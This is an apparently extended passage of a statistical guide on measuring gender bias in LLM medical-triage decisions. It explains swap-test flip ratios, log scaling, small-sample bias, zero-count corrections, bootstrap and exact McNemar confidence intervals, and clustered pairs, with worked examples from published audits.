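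The 30 repeats rule out run-to-run variation as the explanation for this gap, which a single run of each version could not have done. They don't show how Claude treats young women in general, because the study contains only one set of symptoms. Another 3,000 runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't add a second set. Wong's other results show that one case is a poor predictor of another. When the patient was 38 instead of 25, Claude chose the emergency room every time for both the man and the woman, while Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 10 of 30 runs for the man and none for the woman.

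These are also not error rates, because Wong had no clinician's judgment as a reference. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for a woman also called for prompt or urgent assessment, so the three-way choice of action may exaggerate the gap.

The diagnoses don't neatly fit Wong's explanation of the gap. Claude named raised pressure without a known cause in all 30 runs for the 25-year-old man, as it did for the woman, but in 29 of the man's runs it also listed a possible mass in the skull. Gemini mentioned a mass in 26 of its 30 diagnoses for the 25-year-old woman but never sent her to the emergency room.

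### Why the two designs disagree

A comparison of error rates and a swap test can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either containing a mistake.

One reason is case mix. Suppose a model undertriages 30% of patients with abdominal pain and 10% of patients with injuries, whatever their gender. If 60% of the women and 50% of the men have abdominal pain, and the rest have injuries, the model undertriages 22% of the women (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%) and 20% of the men. This is the same gap as in the worked example, even though the model might never change its answer in a swap test. Comparing women and men with the same complaint would remove the gap here, but investigators can only adjust for recorded differences.

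Another reason is that the reference may itself be biased. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all belong at level 2, but nurses wrongly put 20 of the women and 10 of the men at level 3. Measured against the nurses' levels, a model that copies them has no undertriage gap, while a model that correctly puts everyone at level 2 appears to overtriage 20% of the women and 10% of the men, and so to favor women. Young and Matthews acknowledge this weakness in their accuracy figures, which use nurses' levels as the reference. They also cite a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. The flip rate and the F/M ratio don't have this problem because they don't use a reference.

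The two kinds of ratio measure different things, even when the cases are identical and the reference is right. The toy set of 100 pairs had f = 8 and m = 4. If only the less urgent version in each flip is undertriaged, and the model undertriages both versions in another 20 pairs, its undertriage rate is 28% for the female versions and 24% for the male ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.17, while the F/M ratio is 2.0, because the 20 shared errors pull the first ratio toward 1 and don't enter the second. A risk ratio of 1.10 from hospital records therefore can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's F/M ratio of 2.15. Differences are easier to compare, since both designs give 4 percentage points in the toy set.

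Group measures can also conflict. As Young and Matthews note, Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a prediction can't generally satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women need admission, and a model labels each patient "urgent" or "not urgent". In both groups, 60% of patients labeled urgent and 10% of the others need admission, so the calibration gap is zero. Given these rates, the model must label 40% of the men and 20% of the women urgent. It then catches 80% of the men who need admission but only 60% of the women who do.

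DeepSeek met the limits for both the parity difference and the calibration gap despite its F/M ratio of 2.15. Its parity difference of 2.4 points is less than half the limit of 5, but that limit is very loose for a model that changes its answer in only 12% of pairs. If the measure compares the two versions of the same cases, as the results suggest, DeepSeek could have reached 5 points only if the flips across the line between levels 2 and 3 leaned by at least 17 to 7, even if every flip crossed that line. Young and Matthews's first two models, Gemini and Nemotron, were already within the limit at baseline, so they stopped using the parity difference to judge whether a new prompt had helped and used the flip rate and the F/M ratio instead.

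To measure the calibration gap, Young and Matthews looked up what had happened to the real patient behind each case and counted admission, transfer or death as the outcome. Among the cases DeepSeek put at level 2, 58% of women and 57% of men had that outcome. At level 3, the rate was 43% for both. DeepSeek's largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied with Gemini's as the smallest of the five models.

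The lean has little effect on the calibration gap. Suppose a model splits 1,000 cases evenly between levels 2 and 3 when the patient is a man, and the later admission rates are 58% and 43%. When the patient is a woman, it moves 44 of the level 2 cases to level 3, matching DeepSeek's net difference of 4.4 points. If half of those 44 patients are later admitted, the women's rates become 58.8% and 43.6%, and the calibration gap is only 0.8 points. The model would have to move about 136 cases, three times as many, to reach the limit of 3 points.

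Taking absolute values removes the signs of the differences, which are consistent with a lean against women. If a woman has to be sicker than a man to get the same triage level, women should have higher admission rates within each level. DeepSeek's rates for women are equal to men's or one percentage point higher at all five levels. Differences this small would not prove a lean on their own, and an auditor who checked only calibration would have had no reason to look further.

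## How the ratio behaves near parity and with few flips

F/M ratios of 2.0 and 0.5 describe equally strong leans in opposite directions, but 2.0 is one unit away from parity and 0.5 is only half a unit away. The ratio always falls between 0 and 1 for a lean against men, while it can take any value above 1 for a lean against women.

### Putting both directions on one scale

Two ratios show equally strong leans in opposite directions when one is 1 divided by the other. Nemotron-3-Super's ratio of 0.92 is as far toward men as 1.09 is toward women, so its flips lean against men almost as strongly as GPT-4.1-Nano's, at 1.11, lean against women. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio is 2.15, and an equally strong lean against men would have a ratio of 0.47. On a chart with a linear axis, DeepSeek's lean would look more than twice as large as that one, because 2.15 is 1.15 above 1 and 0.47 is only 0.53 below it.

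Taking the logarithm removes this distortion, as it did for the ratio of undertriage rates. The natural logarithms of 2 and 0.5 are 0.69 and -0.69, equally far from 0, which is the logarithm of 1. Researchers who combine medical trial results usually analyze ratios this way, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. On the log scale, GPT-4.1-Nano is at 0.10 and Nemotron is at -0.08.

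The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) describes a way to make ratios symmetric around parity without logarithms, for indices that compare girls' and boys' schooling. The method inverts any ratio above 1 and subtracts the result from 2. A ratio of 2.0 becomes 1.5 and a ratio of 0.5 stays as it is, so both are half a unit from parity. However, the 1.5 is no longer a ratio, and a reader who missed the explanation would misread it.

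### What a ratio close to 1 means

The earlier formula for converting a difference into a ratio was R = (flip rate + net difference) / (flip rate - net difference). Write d for the net difference divided by the flip rate, which is the surplus of flips in one direction as a share of all flips. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the flip rate gives:

R = (1 + d) / (1 - d) = 1 + 2d / (1 - d)

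When d is small, 1 - d is close to 1, and so:

**R ≈ 1 + 2 × (net difference / flip rate)**

Ratios slightly above 1 sound larger than they are, because near parity the ratio's distance from 1 is about twice d, the difference between the shares of flips that go against the female and male versions. At a ratio of 1.10, 52.4% of the flips go against the female version and 47.6% against the male version, so d is only 4.8 percentage points. A split of 55 to 45 would be a ratio of 1.22. If the model flips in 10% of pairs, a ratio of 1.10 means about one more flip against the female version than against the male version in every 210 pairs.

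The approximation 1 + 2d works well for Nemotron, where 1 + 2 × (-1.8 / 43.8) gives the published 0.92. For the Bordeaux study, it gives 1.26, while the exact formula gives 1.30. When the true ratio is 2, it gives only 1.67. Using 2d to estimate the natural logarithm of R works over a wider range and gives a ratio of 1.95 when the true ratio is 2.

### How much one flip matters

If one flip had gone the other way, the surplus f - m would change by 2 and d would change by 2 / (f + m). Near parity, the ratio would change by about twice as much as d, or 4 / (f + m). With 50 flips split 25 to 25, moving one flip makes the split 26 to 24 and the ratio 1.08, so no value between 1 and 1.08 is possible. With 11 flips, a ratio of 1 is impossible, and the closest possible values are 6 / 5 = 1.20 and 5 / 6 = 0.83.

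A single flip matters more further from parity. Reversing the direction of one flip changes the ratio R by about (1 + R)² / (f + m). Young and Matthews found a ratio of 9.10 for DeepSeek on chest pain, from 91 flips against the female version and 10 against the male version. If one of those flips had gone the other way, the ratio would have been 10.2 or 8.2. The lean would be clear in any of these cases, but the decimals in 9.10 mean very little.

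Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem, because the F/M ratio has the same form as the odds ratio they calculate from matched pairs of patients. In *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, a textbook chapter for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Breslow and Day analyze a study of 63 women with cancer of the womb lining, each paired with a similar woman without it. In 29 pairs only the woman with cancer had taken estrogen, and in 3 pairs only the other woman had, so the ratio is 29 / 3 = 9.67. If one of those 32 pairs had gone the other way, the ratio would have risen to 15.0 or fallen to 7.0.

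EQUITRIAGE's blind prompt, which omits name, age and gender, shows how far a ratio can be from 1 when there are few flips. The model receives the same text for both versions of a case, so the true ratio should be 1. DeepSeek still changed its answer in 11.9% of pairs, or about 1,110 flips, and its ratio was 1.00. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 0.5% of pairs, and its ratio was 1.22. The only counts that fit both of Gemini's published figures are f = 28 and m = 23. If three of those 51 flips had gone the other way, the ratio would have been 0.96. In 58% of sets of 51 fair coin tosses, the split would be at least as uneven as 28 to 23.

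Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, which is much better evidence that the blind prompt worked than the change in its ratio from 1.34 to 1.22. Young and Matthews present that change as a reduction in Gemini's lean, but with so few flips left, the ratio could easily have come out above 1.34 or below 1.

### Why ratios average too high

The female-to-male ratio averages above 1 even when a model has no lean. Such a model is as likely to split 50 flips 30 to 20 as 20 to 30, and those splits give ratios of 1.50 and 0.67, which average 1.08. Every other pair of mirror-image splits also averages above 1. The excess is roughly 2 / (f + m), so the average ratio is about 1.04 with 50 flips and 1.002 with 1,000.

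This problem appears when someone averages many ratios. It doesn't make a single audit more likely to find a lean against women, since f is larger than m exactly as often as it is smaller. The male-to-female ratio also averages 1.04, so the problem doesn't come from putting women in the numerator.

*Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) measures the same bias for odds ratios from two unmatched groups. Liu built a population of 10,000 with a true ratio of 1.49 and drew 50,000 samples of 100 people from it. The estimates averaged 1.63, which is 9% too high. With a true ratio of 9.33, they averaged 11.15, which is 20% too high. The bias was much smaller in real data on bullying and depression in nearly 4,000 young people, about 0.02 on a ratio of 1.92. For swapped pairs at parity, f / m and m / f behave identically and both average too high, so Liu's statement that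 inverting a ratio reverses the direction of its bias can't be right there.

Averaging ratios on the log scale keeps equal and opposite leans from producing a false overall lean. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, but the average of their logarithms is 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1, their geometric mean.

The average of the five baseline female-to-male ratios in EQUITRIAGE depends on the type of mean used. Their arithmetic mean is 1.29, but averaging the male-to-female ratios and inverting the result gives 1.17. The geometric mean is 1.22 either way.

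An ordinary average can be useless when the data are very uneven. In one task in *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyzes microscope images, 83% of the odds ratios were exactly zero, but a few enormous values raised the average to 32.1. *MorphoHELM* now reports the geometric mean, after adjusting the tables that contained a zero, because a single ratio of zero would make the whole geometric mean zero.

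### Dividing the larger count by the smaller

Some auditors ignore direction and always divide the larger count by the smaller. This ratio is never below 1, so chance can only raise it. For a model that leans toward neither sex, it averages 1.18 with 100 flips.

The table below gives the averages for a model with no lean. The averages exclude sets in which either count is zero, which matters only in the first row.

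| Number of flips | Ratio after moving one flip from an even split | Average of f / m | Average of larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 1.002 | 1.05 |

For an even-handed model, the larger-over-smaller ratio averages 1.52 with 20 flips and 1.05 with 1,000. An auditor comparing two such models by this ratio would usually find that the one with 20 flips seemed much more biased, only because it flipped less often.

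Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this problem is common in fairness research. They examined six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the ratio of the highest group score to the lowest, which is available in Microsoft's Fairlearn software. In simulations, all six overstated the differences, even when every group had the same true performance. The overstatement grew as they divided the same 5,000 people into more, smaller groups.

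Adding a confidence interval may not help. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of one of the six measures, the variance between groups, using groups that did not differ. None of the ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero. A bootstrap interval for the ratio of the larger count to the smaller has a similar defect if each resample also divides the larger count by the smaller, because no resampled ratio can then fall below 1.

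An auditor can make the same mistake unintentionally by reporting an F/M ratio when women fare worse and an M/F ratio when men do, since this divides the larger count by the smaller.

### Zero counts

The ratio is infinite if only m is 0, zero if only f is 0, and undefined if both are 0. Zeros are common when flips are few and the lean is strong. If 90% of a model's flips tend to go against the female version, a true ratio of 9, there is a 35% chance that a set of 10 flips will include none against the male version. Breslow and Day had an extreme case when they divided their cancer pairs by blood pressure to study gallbladder disease. One group had only one mismatched pair, so its ratio could only be 0 or infinity.

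The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count, which makes the ratio (f + 0.5) / (m + 0.5). With f = 6 and m = 0, this gives 13. Adding 1 to each count instead gives 7. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the size of the ratio depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes a similar sensitivity in confidence intervals, and warns that adding to the counts makes a study look larger than it was. In a swap test, adding 0.5 to each count is equivalent to adding one invented flip, split evenly between women and men.

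If there are no flips, the repaired ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, but this is not evidence of parity. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, tells researchers that trials with no events contribute no information about a ratio, and the same is true of a set of pairs with no flips. Such a set does show that the model rarely reacts to gender, but the flip rate already measures that.

Adding 0.5 is more useful for averaging logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Put the odds on your side* (2018) calls this the Haldane-Anscombe correction. According to *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables* (2012), Walter and Cook compared several estimators in 1991 and found that the corrected logarithm did well on bias and overall error. The corrected ratio itself is still biased upward, averaging 1.04 for an even-handed model with 50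 flips.

Statisticians differ on whether to add 0.5 every time or only when a count is zero. *MorphoHELM* adds it only when there is a zero, because it found that correcting every table moved the expected odds ratio away from 1 when there was no real association. This objection doesn't apply to the F/M ratio, because with no lean, f and m are interchangeable, so adding the same amount to both can't favor either direction on the log scale.

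A different correction, f / (m + 1), removes almost all of the upward bias. *A Small Sample Correction for Estimating Attributable Risk in Case-Control Studies* (2008) attributes it to Jewell. But it is a poor choice for reporting a single audit, because it turns an even split of 25 to 25 into 0.96, whichever sex is in the numerator. Jewell thought such corrections were mainly useful as a warning that a sample is small. The correction changes DeepSeek's overall ratio by less than 0.01 but lowers its chest-pain ratio from 9.10 to 8.27, a sign that 10 flips against the male version is a small count.

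The share of flips against the female version avoids most of these difficulties. With 6 flips against the female version and 0 against the male, the share is 100% and needs no correction. Changing the direction of one flip always moves it by 1 / (f + m), however uneven the split, and on average it equals the true share. It is undefined only when there are no flips. It can still mislead readers who don't know how many flips there were, because a model with no lean will have all six flips go the same way in about 1 of every 32 sets of six.

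### A simulation to repeat

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check these figures by treating each flip as the toss of a fair coin.

1. In cell A1, enter =BINOM.INV(50, 0.5, RAND()). This is f, the number of heads in 50 tosses.
2. In B1, enter =50-A1. This is m.
3. In C1, enter =A1/B1, the F/M ratio.
4. In D1, enter =MAX(A1,B1)/MIN(A1,B1), the larger count over the smaller.
5. In E1, enter =LN(C1), the logarithm of the ratio.
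6. Copy the row down 10,000 times and average columns C, D and E.

Column C should average about 1.04 and column D about 1.28. Column E should average close to 0, and applying =EXP() to that average gives a geometric mean of about 1.00.

In about 48% of the rows, the ratio in column C will be below 0.8 or above 1.25. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule from employment law to F/M ratios would therefore flag an even-handed model about half the time. With 1,000 flips instead of 50, the rule would flag fewer than one row in 1,000.

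Changing 0.5 to 0.524 simulates a model with a true ratio of 1.10. With 50 flips, about three rows out of ten will have an observed ratio below 1, and an audit with that result would get the direction of the lean wrong.

### Rules for using the ratio

Auditors should decide which count goes on top before they see any results, and keep that order for every model and prompt. United Nations guidance usually puts the group more likely to be disadvantaged on top, which would also give F/M here. But its education indices mostly count good outcomes, so a value below 1 signals a disadvantage for girls, the reverse of the F/M ratio. Each chart or table should state whether a ratio above 1 signals a disadvantage for women or for men.

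Ratios belong on a log axis, where 0.5 and 2 are the same distance from 1. The labels can still show ordinary ratios, so readers don't need to understand logarithms. Any average of ratios should be a geometric mean, although combining real subgroups also requires deciding how much weight each should get.

Most importantly, the counts f and m should appear next to every ratio. A ratio of 1.22 could come from 28 flips against 23, as it did for Gemini, or from 2,800 against 2,300, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce.

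## Computing the confidence interval

A confidence interval for an F/M ratio can be calculated from f, m and N alone, without the individual pairs. A bootstrap, a one-line formula and an exact calculation give nearly the same limits with a thousand flips. The limits start to differ at around fifty flips, and the bootstrap fails when f or m is three or fewer.

### The bootstrap step by step

Young and Matthews use a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs, so the two versions of a case stay together. It has six steps.

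1. Label each of the N pairs as a flip against the female version, a flip against the male version, or no flip.
2. Draw N pairs at random, returning each one after drawing it.
3. Count the two kinds of flip in the new set. Call the counts f* and m*.
4. Calculate f* / m* and store it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 ratios.
6. Sort the ratios. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th, which leaves 250 ratios beyond each end.

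Because there are only three kinds of pair, a program can draw the counts directly. This Python code does so for DeepSeek-V3.1's baseline result, with f and m reconstructed from the published flip rate and ratio:

```python
import numpy as np
f, m, N = 766, 356, 9346
rng = np.random.default_rng(42)
draws = rng.multinomial(N, [f/N, m/N, 1 - (f + m)/N], size=10_000)
print(np.percentile(draws[:, 0] / draws[:, 1], [2.5, 97.5]))
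```

The 42 is a seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers so that a rerun gives the same answer. A different seed would usually move DeepSeek's limits by less than 0.01.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Step 6 produces a percentile interval. The basic interval uses the same 10,000 ratios but reflects them around the observed ratio R. The reasoning is that if resampled ratios often land far above the observed one, then the observed one may itself have landed far above the truth, so the long tail belongs on the lower side:

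- lower limit = 2R - (97.5th percentile)
- upper limit = 2R - (2.5th percentile)

The same resamples can give different intervals depending on the method, as Gemini-3-Flash's result under the blind prompt shows. The ratio is 1.22, and the published percentile interval is [0.71, 2.20]. The basic interval, which reflects the percentile limits around the estimate, is [0.24, 1.73]. Doing the reflection on the log scale and converting back gives [0.68, 2.10]. Computing the basic interval for the male-to-female ratio and inverting it gives [0.84, 4.33].

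The percentile interval doesn't have this problem, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the ratios. The 250th smallest ratio also has the 250th smallest logarithm, so the limits are the same on either scale. Breheny's *Bootstrap confidence intervals* gives the general rule that no order-preserving transformation affects the percentile interval. Inverting the ratio reverses the order, which only swaps the two limits.

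The basic interval on the raw scale can include negative values, which are impossible for a ratio. For DeepSeek's chest-pain ratio of 9.10, the 97.5th percentile of the resampled ratios is about 21, so the basic interval's lower limit would be about 2 × 9.10 - 21 = -3. An auditor who wants a basic interval should calculate it on the log scale.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval also reads its limits from the sorted ratios, but it adjusts which percentiles to read. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, give the formula:

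percentile to use = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 - a(z₀ + z)) )

In the formula, z is -1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentile, so Φ(1.96) is 97.5%. The bias corrector, z₀, is zero if exactly half of the resampled ratios fall below the observed one. The acceleration, a, reflects how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. When z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

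For DeepSeek's chest-pain flips, z₀ is about -0.05 and a is about -0.04. BCa therefore uses roughly the 1st and 96th percentiles, which lowers the upper limit from about 21 to about 19. The correction is tiny for Gemini, which has 28 flips against 23.

BCa is also unaffected by taking logarithms, and in theory its accuracy improves faster than the percentile interval's as the data grow. But R Documentation's *BCa* warns that the method needs many resamples, because the adjusted percentiles can be more extreme than the usual ones, and that its error rate tends to be well above the stated one in samples of around ten.

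### A formula that needs only f and m

The F/M ratio also has a simple standard error on the log scale. If the auditor had chosen other cases, f would have varied, with a variance of about f(1 - f/N). Taking the logarithm of a count divides its variance by roughly the square of the count, so:

- the variance of ln f is about 1/f - 1/N
- the variance of ln m is about 1/m - 1/N
- the covariance of ln f and ln m is about -1/N, because a pair that flips one way can't also flip the other way

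The logarithm of the ratio is ln f - ln m. Its variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the terms in N cancel:

**standard error of ln R = √(1/f + 1/m)**

The 95% interval is then R divided and multiplied by exp(1.96 × standard error). For DeepSeek:

1. R = 766 / 356 = 2.15.
2. The standard error is √(1/766 + 1/356) = 0.0641.
3. exp(1.96 × 0.0641) = 1.134.
4. The limits are 2.15 / 1.134 = 1.90 and 2.15 × 1.134 = 2.44.

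Young and Matthews published the same limits from 10,000 resamples. The table below repeats the check for three other results, all from the same 9,346 pairs. The numbers of flips are approximate, except for Gemini's.

| Model and prompt | Flips | F/M ratio | Formula | Published bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super, step-by-step | 5,970 | 0.90 | [0.86, 0.95] | [0.86, 0.95] |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, baseline | 1,120 | 2.15 | [1.90, 2.44] | [1.90, 2.44] |
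| GPT-4.1-Nano, blind | 450 | 0.99 | [0.82, 1.19] | [0.82, 1.18] |
| Gemini-3-Flash, blind | 51 | 1.22 | [0.70, 2.11] | [0.71, 2.20] |

The formula is good enough for most audits, and a reader can use it to check a published interval in a minute. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly argues that, for model evaluations in general, bootstrapping an average score is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

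The formula no longer contains N, so the width of the interval depends on the number of flips, not the number of pairs. Near parity, f and m are each about half of the flips, and the standard error simplifies to 2 / √(f + m). An auditor can use this to estimate the margin before running the test. The limits are the ratio divided by and multiplied by a factor of about 1.74 with 50 flips, 1.32 with 200, 1.13 with 1,000, and 1.06 with 4,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many flips. If the observed ratio is 1.10, it takes about 1,700 flips for the interval to exclude 1, which means 17,000 pairs if the model flips in 10% of them.

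A large audit can therefore have a wide interval if the model rarely changes its answer. The Bordeaux study had nearly eight times as many pairs as EQUITRIAGE, but the model changed its answer in only 8.4% of them, or about 6,100. The factor for the study's ratio is about 1.05, only slightly smaller than the 1.06 for Nemotron's baseline result, which came from about 4,100 flips in 9,346 pairs.

The same formula works for other confidence levels. A 90% interval, which tests of equivalence use, replaces 1.96 with 1.645.

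### McNemar's test and exact limits

With few flips, the normal curve behind the formula is a poor approximation. An exact method avoids the approximation by treating each flip as a fair coin toss, as the earlier simulation did. McNemar's 1947 test uses only the flipped pairs and measures how surprising their split would be if the model had no lean.

Statisticians use three main versions of the test. For the toy set's 8 flips against 4, they work as follows:

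- **Exact.** In 12 fair tosses, the chance of 8 or more heads is 794 / 4,096, or 19.4%. Doubling this to allow for a lean in either direction gives p = 0.39.
- **Mid-p.** This subtracts the chance of getting exactly 8 heads, 12.1%, from the exact p-value, giving p = 0.27.
- **Asymptotic.** This uses the normal curve. The statistic is (f - m) / √(f + m) = 4 / √12 = 1.15, so p = 0.25.

The exact version guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but because counts are whole numbers, the actual rate is usually far lower, which makes the test more likely to miss a real lean. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The asymptotic test's rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never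 exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although this is not mathematically guaranteed. The mid-p test was almost as likely as the asymptotic test to detect a real difference.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test if small breaches of the 5% level are acceptable. They advise against ever reporting the exact test or the asymptotic test with a "continuity correction", which approximates the exact one. However, StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* tells users to rely on the exact test and includes the asymptotic one "for interest only". The exact test suits an auditor who needs a strict guarantee against false alarms, for instance before making a public accusation. For routine audits, the mid-p test is the better default because missing a real lean also does harm.

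The choice between the exact and mid-p methods can change whether a result is significant at the 5% level, even in a fairly large study. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of a trial of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. Only these 22 patients provide evidence about the direction of change. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

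Each version of the test has a matching confidence interval. The method finds limits for the share of flips that go against the female version, then converts each limit s into a ratio, s / (1 - s). *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) works through an example with counts of 2 and 9. The ratio is 0.22, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the exact interval is [0.023, 1.074], which includes 1, as expected when p is above 0.05.

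- **Clopper-Pearson** limits match the exact test. In a spreadsheet, the limits for the share are =BETA.INV(0.025, f, m+1) and =BETA.INV(0.975, f+1, m).
- **Mid-p** limits match the mid-p test. They have no simple formula, but statistical packages calculate them.
- **Wilson** limits match the asymptotic test. After conversion to a ratio, they are R divided and multiplied by exp(2 × asinh(0.98 × standard error)), where the standard error is √(1/f + 1/m) and asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, =ASINH() in a spreadsheet.

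For Fay's counts, the Wilson interval is [0.05, 0.91], which excludes 1. The asymptotic test is also significant, with p = 0.035. An auditor who takes the test from one family of methods and the interval from another can report a significant lean with an interval that includes 1.

The table compares the methods on three sets of flips: the toy set, Gemini's blind result and DeepSeek's chest-pain result.

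| Method | 8 against 4 | 28 against 23 | 91 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | [0.60, 6.64] | [0.70, 2.11] | [4.7, 17.5] |
| Wilson | [0.64, 6.24] | [0.71, 2.10] | [4.8, 17.3] |
| Mid-p | [0.60, 7.61] | [0.70, 2.13] | [4.9, 18.5] |
| Clopper-Pearson | [0.54, 9.08] | [0.68, 2.21] | [4.7, 19.6] |

The four methods give similar lower limits throughout. They differ mostly in their upper limits, which depend heavily on the smaller count. For DeepSeek's baseline flips, all four agree to within 0.01.

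Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several of these methods on simulated model evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve.) Normal-curve and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% normal-curve intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. These simulations measured accuracy scores, but a share of flips is also a proportion, with the number of flips in place of the number of questions. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to a statistics package, recommends either mid-p limits or a refined method related to Wilson's for ratios from matched pairs.

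### The interval for the net difference

To get an interval for the net difference, score each pair +1 if it flips against the female version, -1 if it flips against the male version and 0 if it doesn't flip. The net difference, d, is the average score. The average squared score is the flip rate, so the variance of the scores is the flip rate minus d², and:

**standard error of d = √((flip rate - d²) / N)**

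For DeepSeek, the standard error is √((0.120 - 0.044²) / 9,346), or 0.36 percentage points. The interval is 4.4 ± 0.7 percentage points, or [3.7, 5.1]. The earlier shortcut, which held the flip rate fixed, gave a slightly narrower interval of [3.7, 5.0].

The Bordeaux study provides an independent check on the formula because Guerra-Adames and colleagues bootstrapped the net difference itself. With a flip rate of 8.4% and 72,444 pairs, the formula gives 1.09 points [0.88, 1.30]; the published interval is [0.89, 1.29]. For Boston, the formula gives 2.18 points [1.65, 2.71]; the published interval is [1.67, 2.74].

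For a fixed set of pairs, a model that flips more often has a narrower confidence interval for its ratio but a wider one for its net difference, as Nemotron's baseline result showed.

With few flips, the simple formulas for the net difference and the ratio can contradict each other, even though a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean that the two counts are equal. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* uses an artificial trial of 46 patients in which 15 responded only to the drug and 6 only to the placebo. The net difference is 19.6 points [0.9, 38.3], which excludes 0, but the ratio is 2.5 [0.97, 6.4], which includes 1. An exact test of whether the two counts differ gives a p-value of 0.078.

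Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that the existing intervals for paired differences performed inadequately, and that the simple one could go outside the range of possible values. His replacements fix this. A later method also removes the contradiction with the exact test because, as *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* explains, its interval excludes zero only when the exact test finds a difference. Fay and Lumbard, in *Exact McNemar (Paired Binary) Test with Difference in Proportions*, document free software that gives this interval for the net difference along with the exact p-value. Extensive numerical checks support the claim that the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but this has not been proved.

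An audit with hundreds of flips in each direction doesn't need these methods. For smaller audits, the Fay and Lumbard interval is a sensible choice if the auditor reports an exact test, although it will be conservative, like the test.

### Where the bootstrap fails

A resample can leave out all the flips on one side. If m = 3, the chance that a resample contains none of those three pairs is about e⁻³, or 5%, and its ratio is then infinite. Because this chance is above 2.5%, the 97.5th percentile is also infinite, and the interval has no upper limit. If m = 4, the chance falls to 1.8% and the upper limit is finite, though still unreliable. If f is 3 or fewer, the lower limit is 0 for the same reason.

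Some programs discard infinite ratios without warning. With m = 3, this removes the top 5% of the ratios, so the reported 97.5th percentile is actually about the 93rd. The interval looks normal, but its upper limit is too low.

If m = 0, every resample has m* = 0, so the bootstrap can't provide an interval. The formula also fails, because it divides by zero, but the exact method still works. With 6 flips against the female version and none against the male version, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 1.18 to infinity. It excludes parity, consistent with the exact p-value of 0.031. The lack of an upper limit is correct, since six flips in one direction are compatible with any lean from slight to total. Six is the smallest number of flips that can exclude parity by this method, because with five flips, all against the female version, the lower limit is 0.92.

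If a model never flips, every bootstrap resample has a net difference of zero, so the interval is [0, 0]. That interval would imply complete certainty that the model has no lean, even if the audit had only 20 pairs.

An auditor can avoid all of these failures by using mid-p or Clopper-Pearson limits whenever the smaller count is below about ten. This matters most for subgroups, because a model with a thousand flips overall may have only a handful in one direction within a subgroup.

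### What to redraw when pairs are related

Every method so far assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs are not independent when the same case appears several times, many cases share a template, or several visits come from one patient.

Suppose an auditor runs the toy set ten times, and the model gives identical answers each time. There are now 80 flips against the female version and 40 against the male version. The ratio is still 2.0, but the formula's interval shrinks from [0.60, 6.64] to [1.37, 2.92]. The new interval excludes 1, so it appears to prove a lean, even though the repeated runs added no information about how the model treats other patients.

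A cluster bootstrap solves this by drawing whole groups of related pairs, with all their flips, instead of individual pairs. In the example, each draw would include a case and all ten of its runs, and the interval would return to about its original width.

The formula has a version for clusters too. Write f_c and m_c for the two kinds of flip in cluster c. Then:

**standard error of ln R = √( sum over clusters of (f_c / f - m_c / m)² )**

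If every pair is its own cluster, the formula reduces to √(1/f + 1/m). In the repeated toy set, each of 8 cases contributes (10/80)² and each of 4 contributes (10/40)². The sum is 0.375, the same as 1/8 + 1/4, so the interval is still [0.60, 6.64]. If the repeated runs had varied at random, the interval would have been somewhat narrower.

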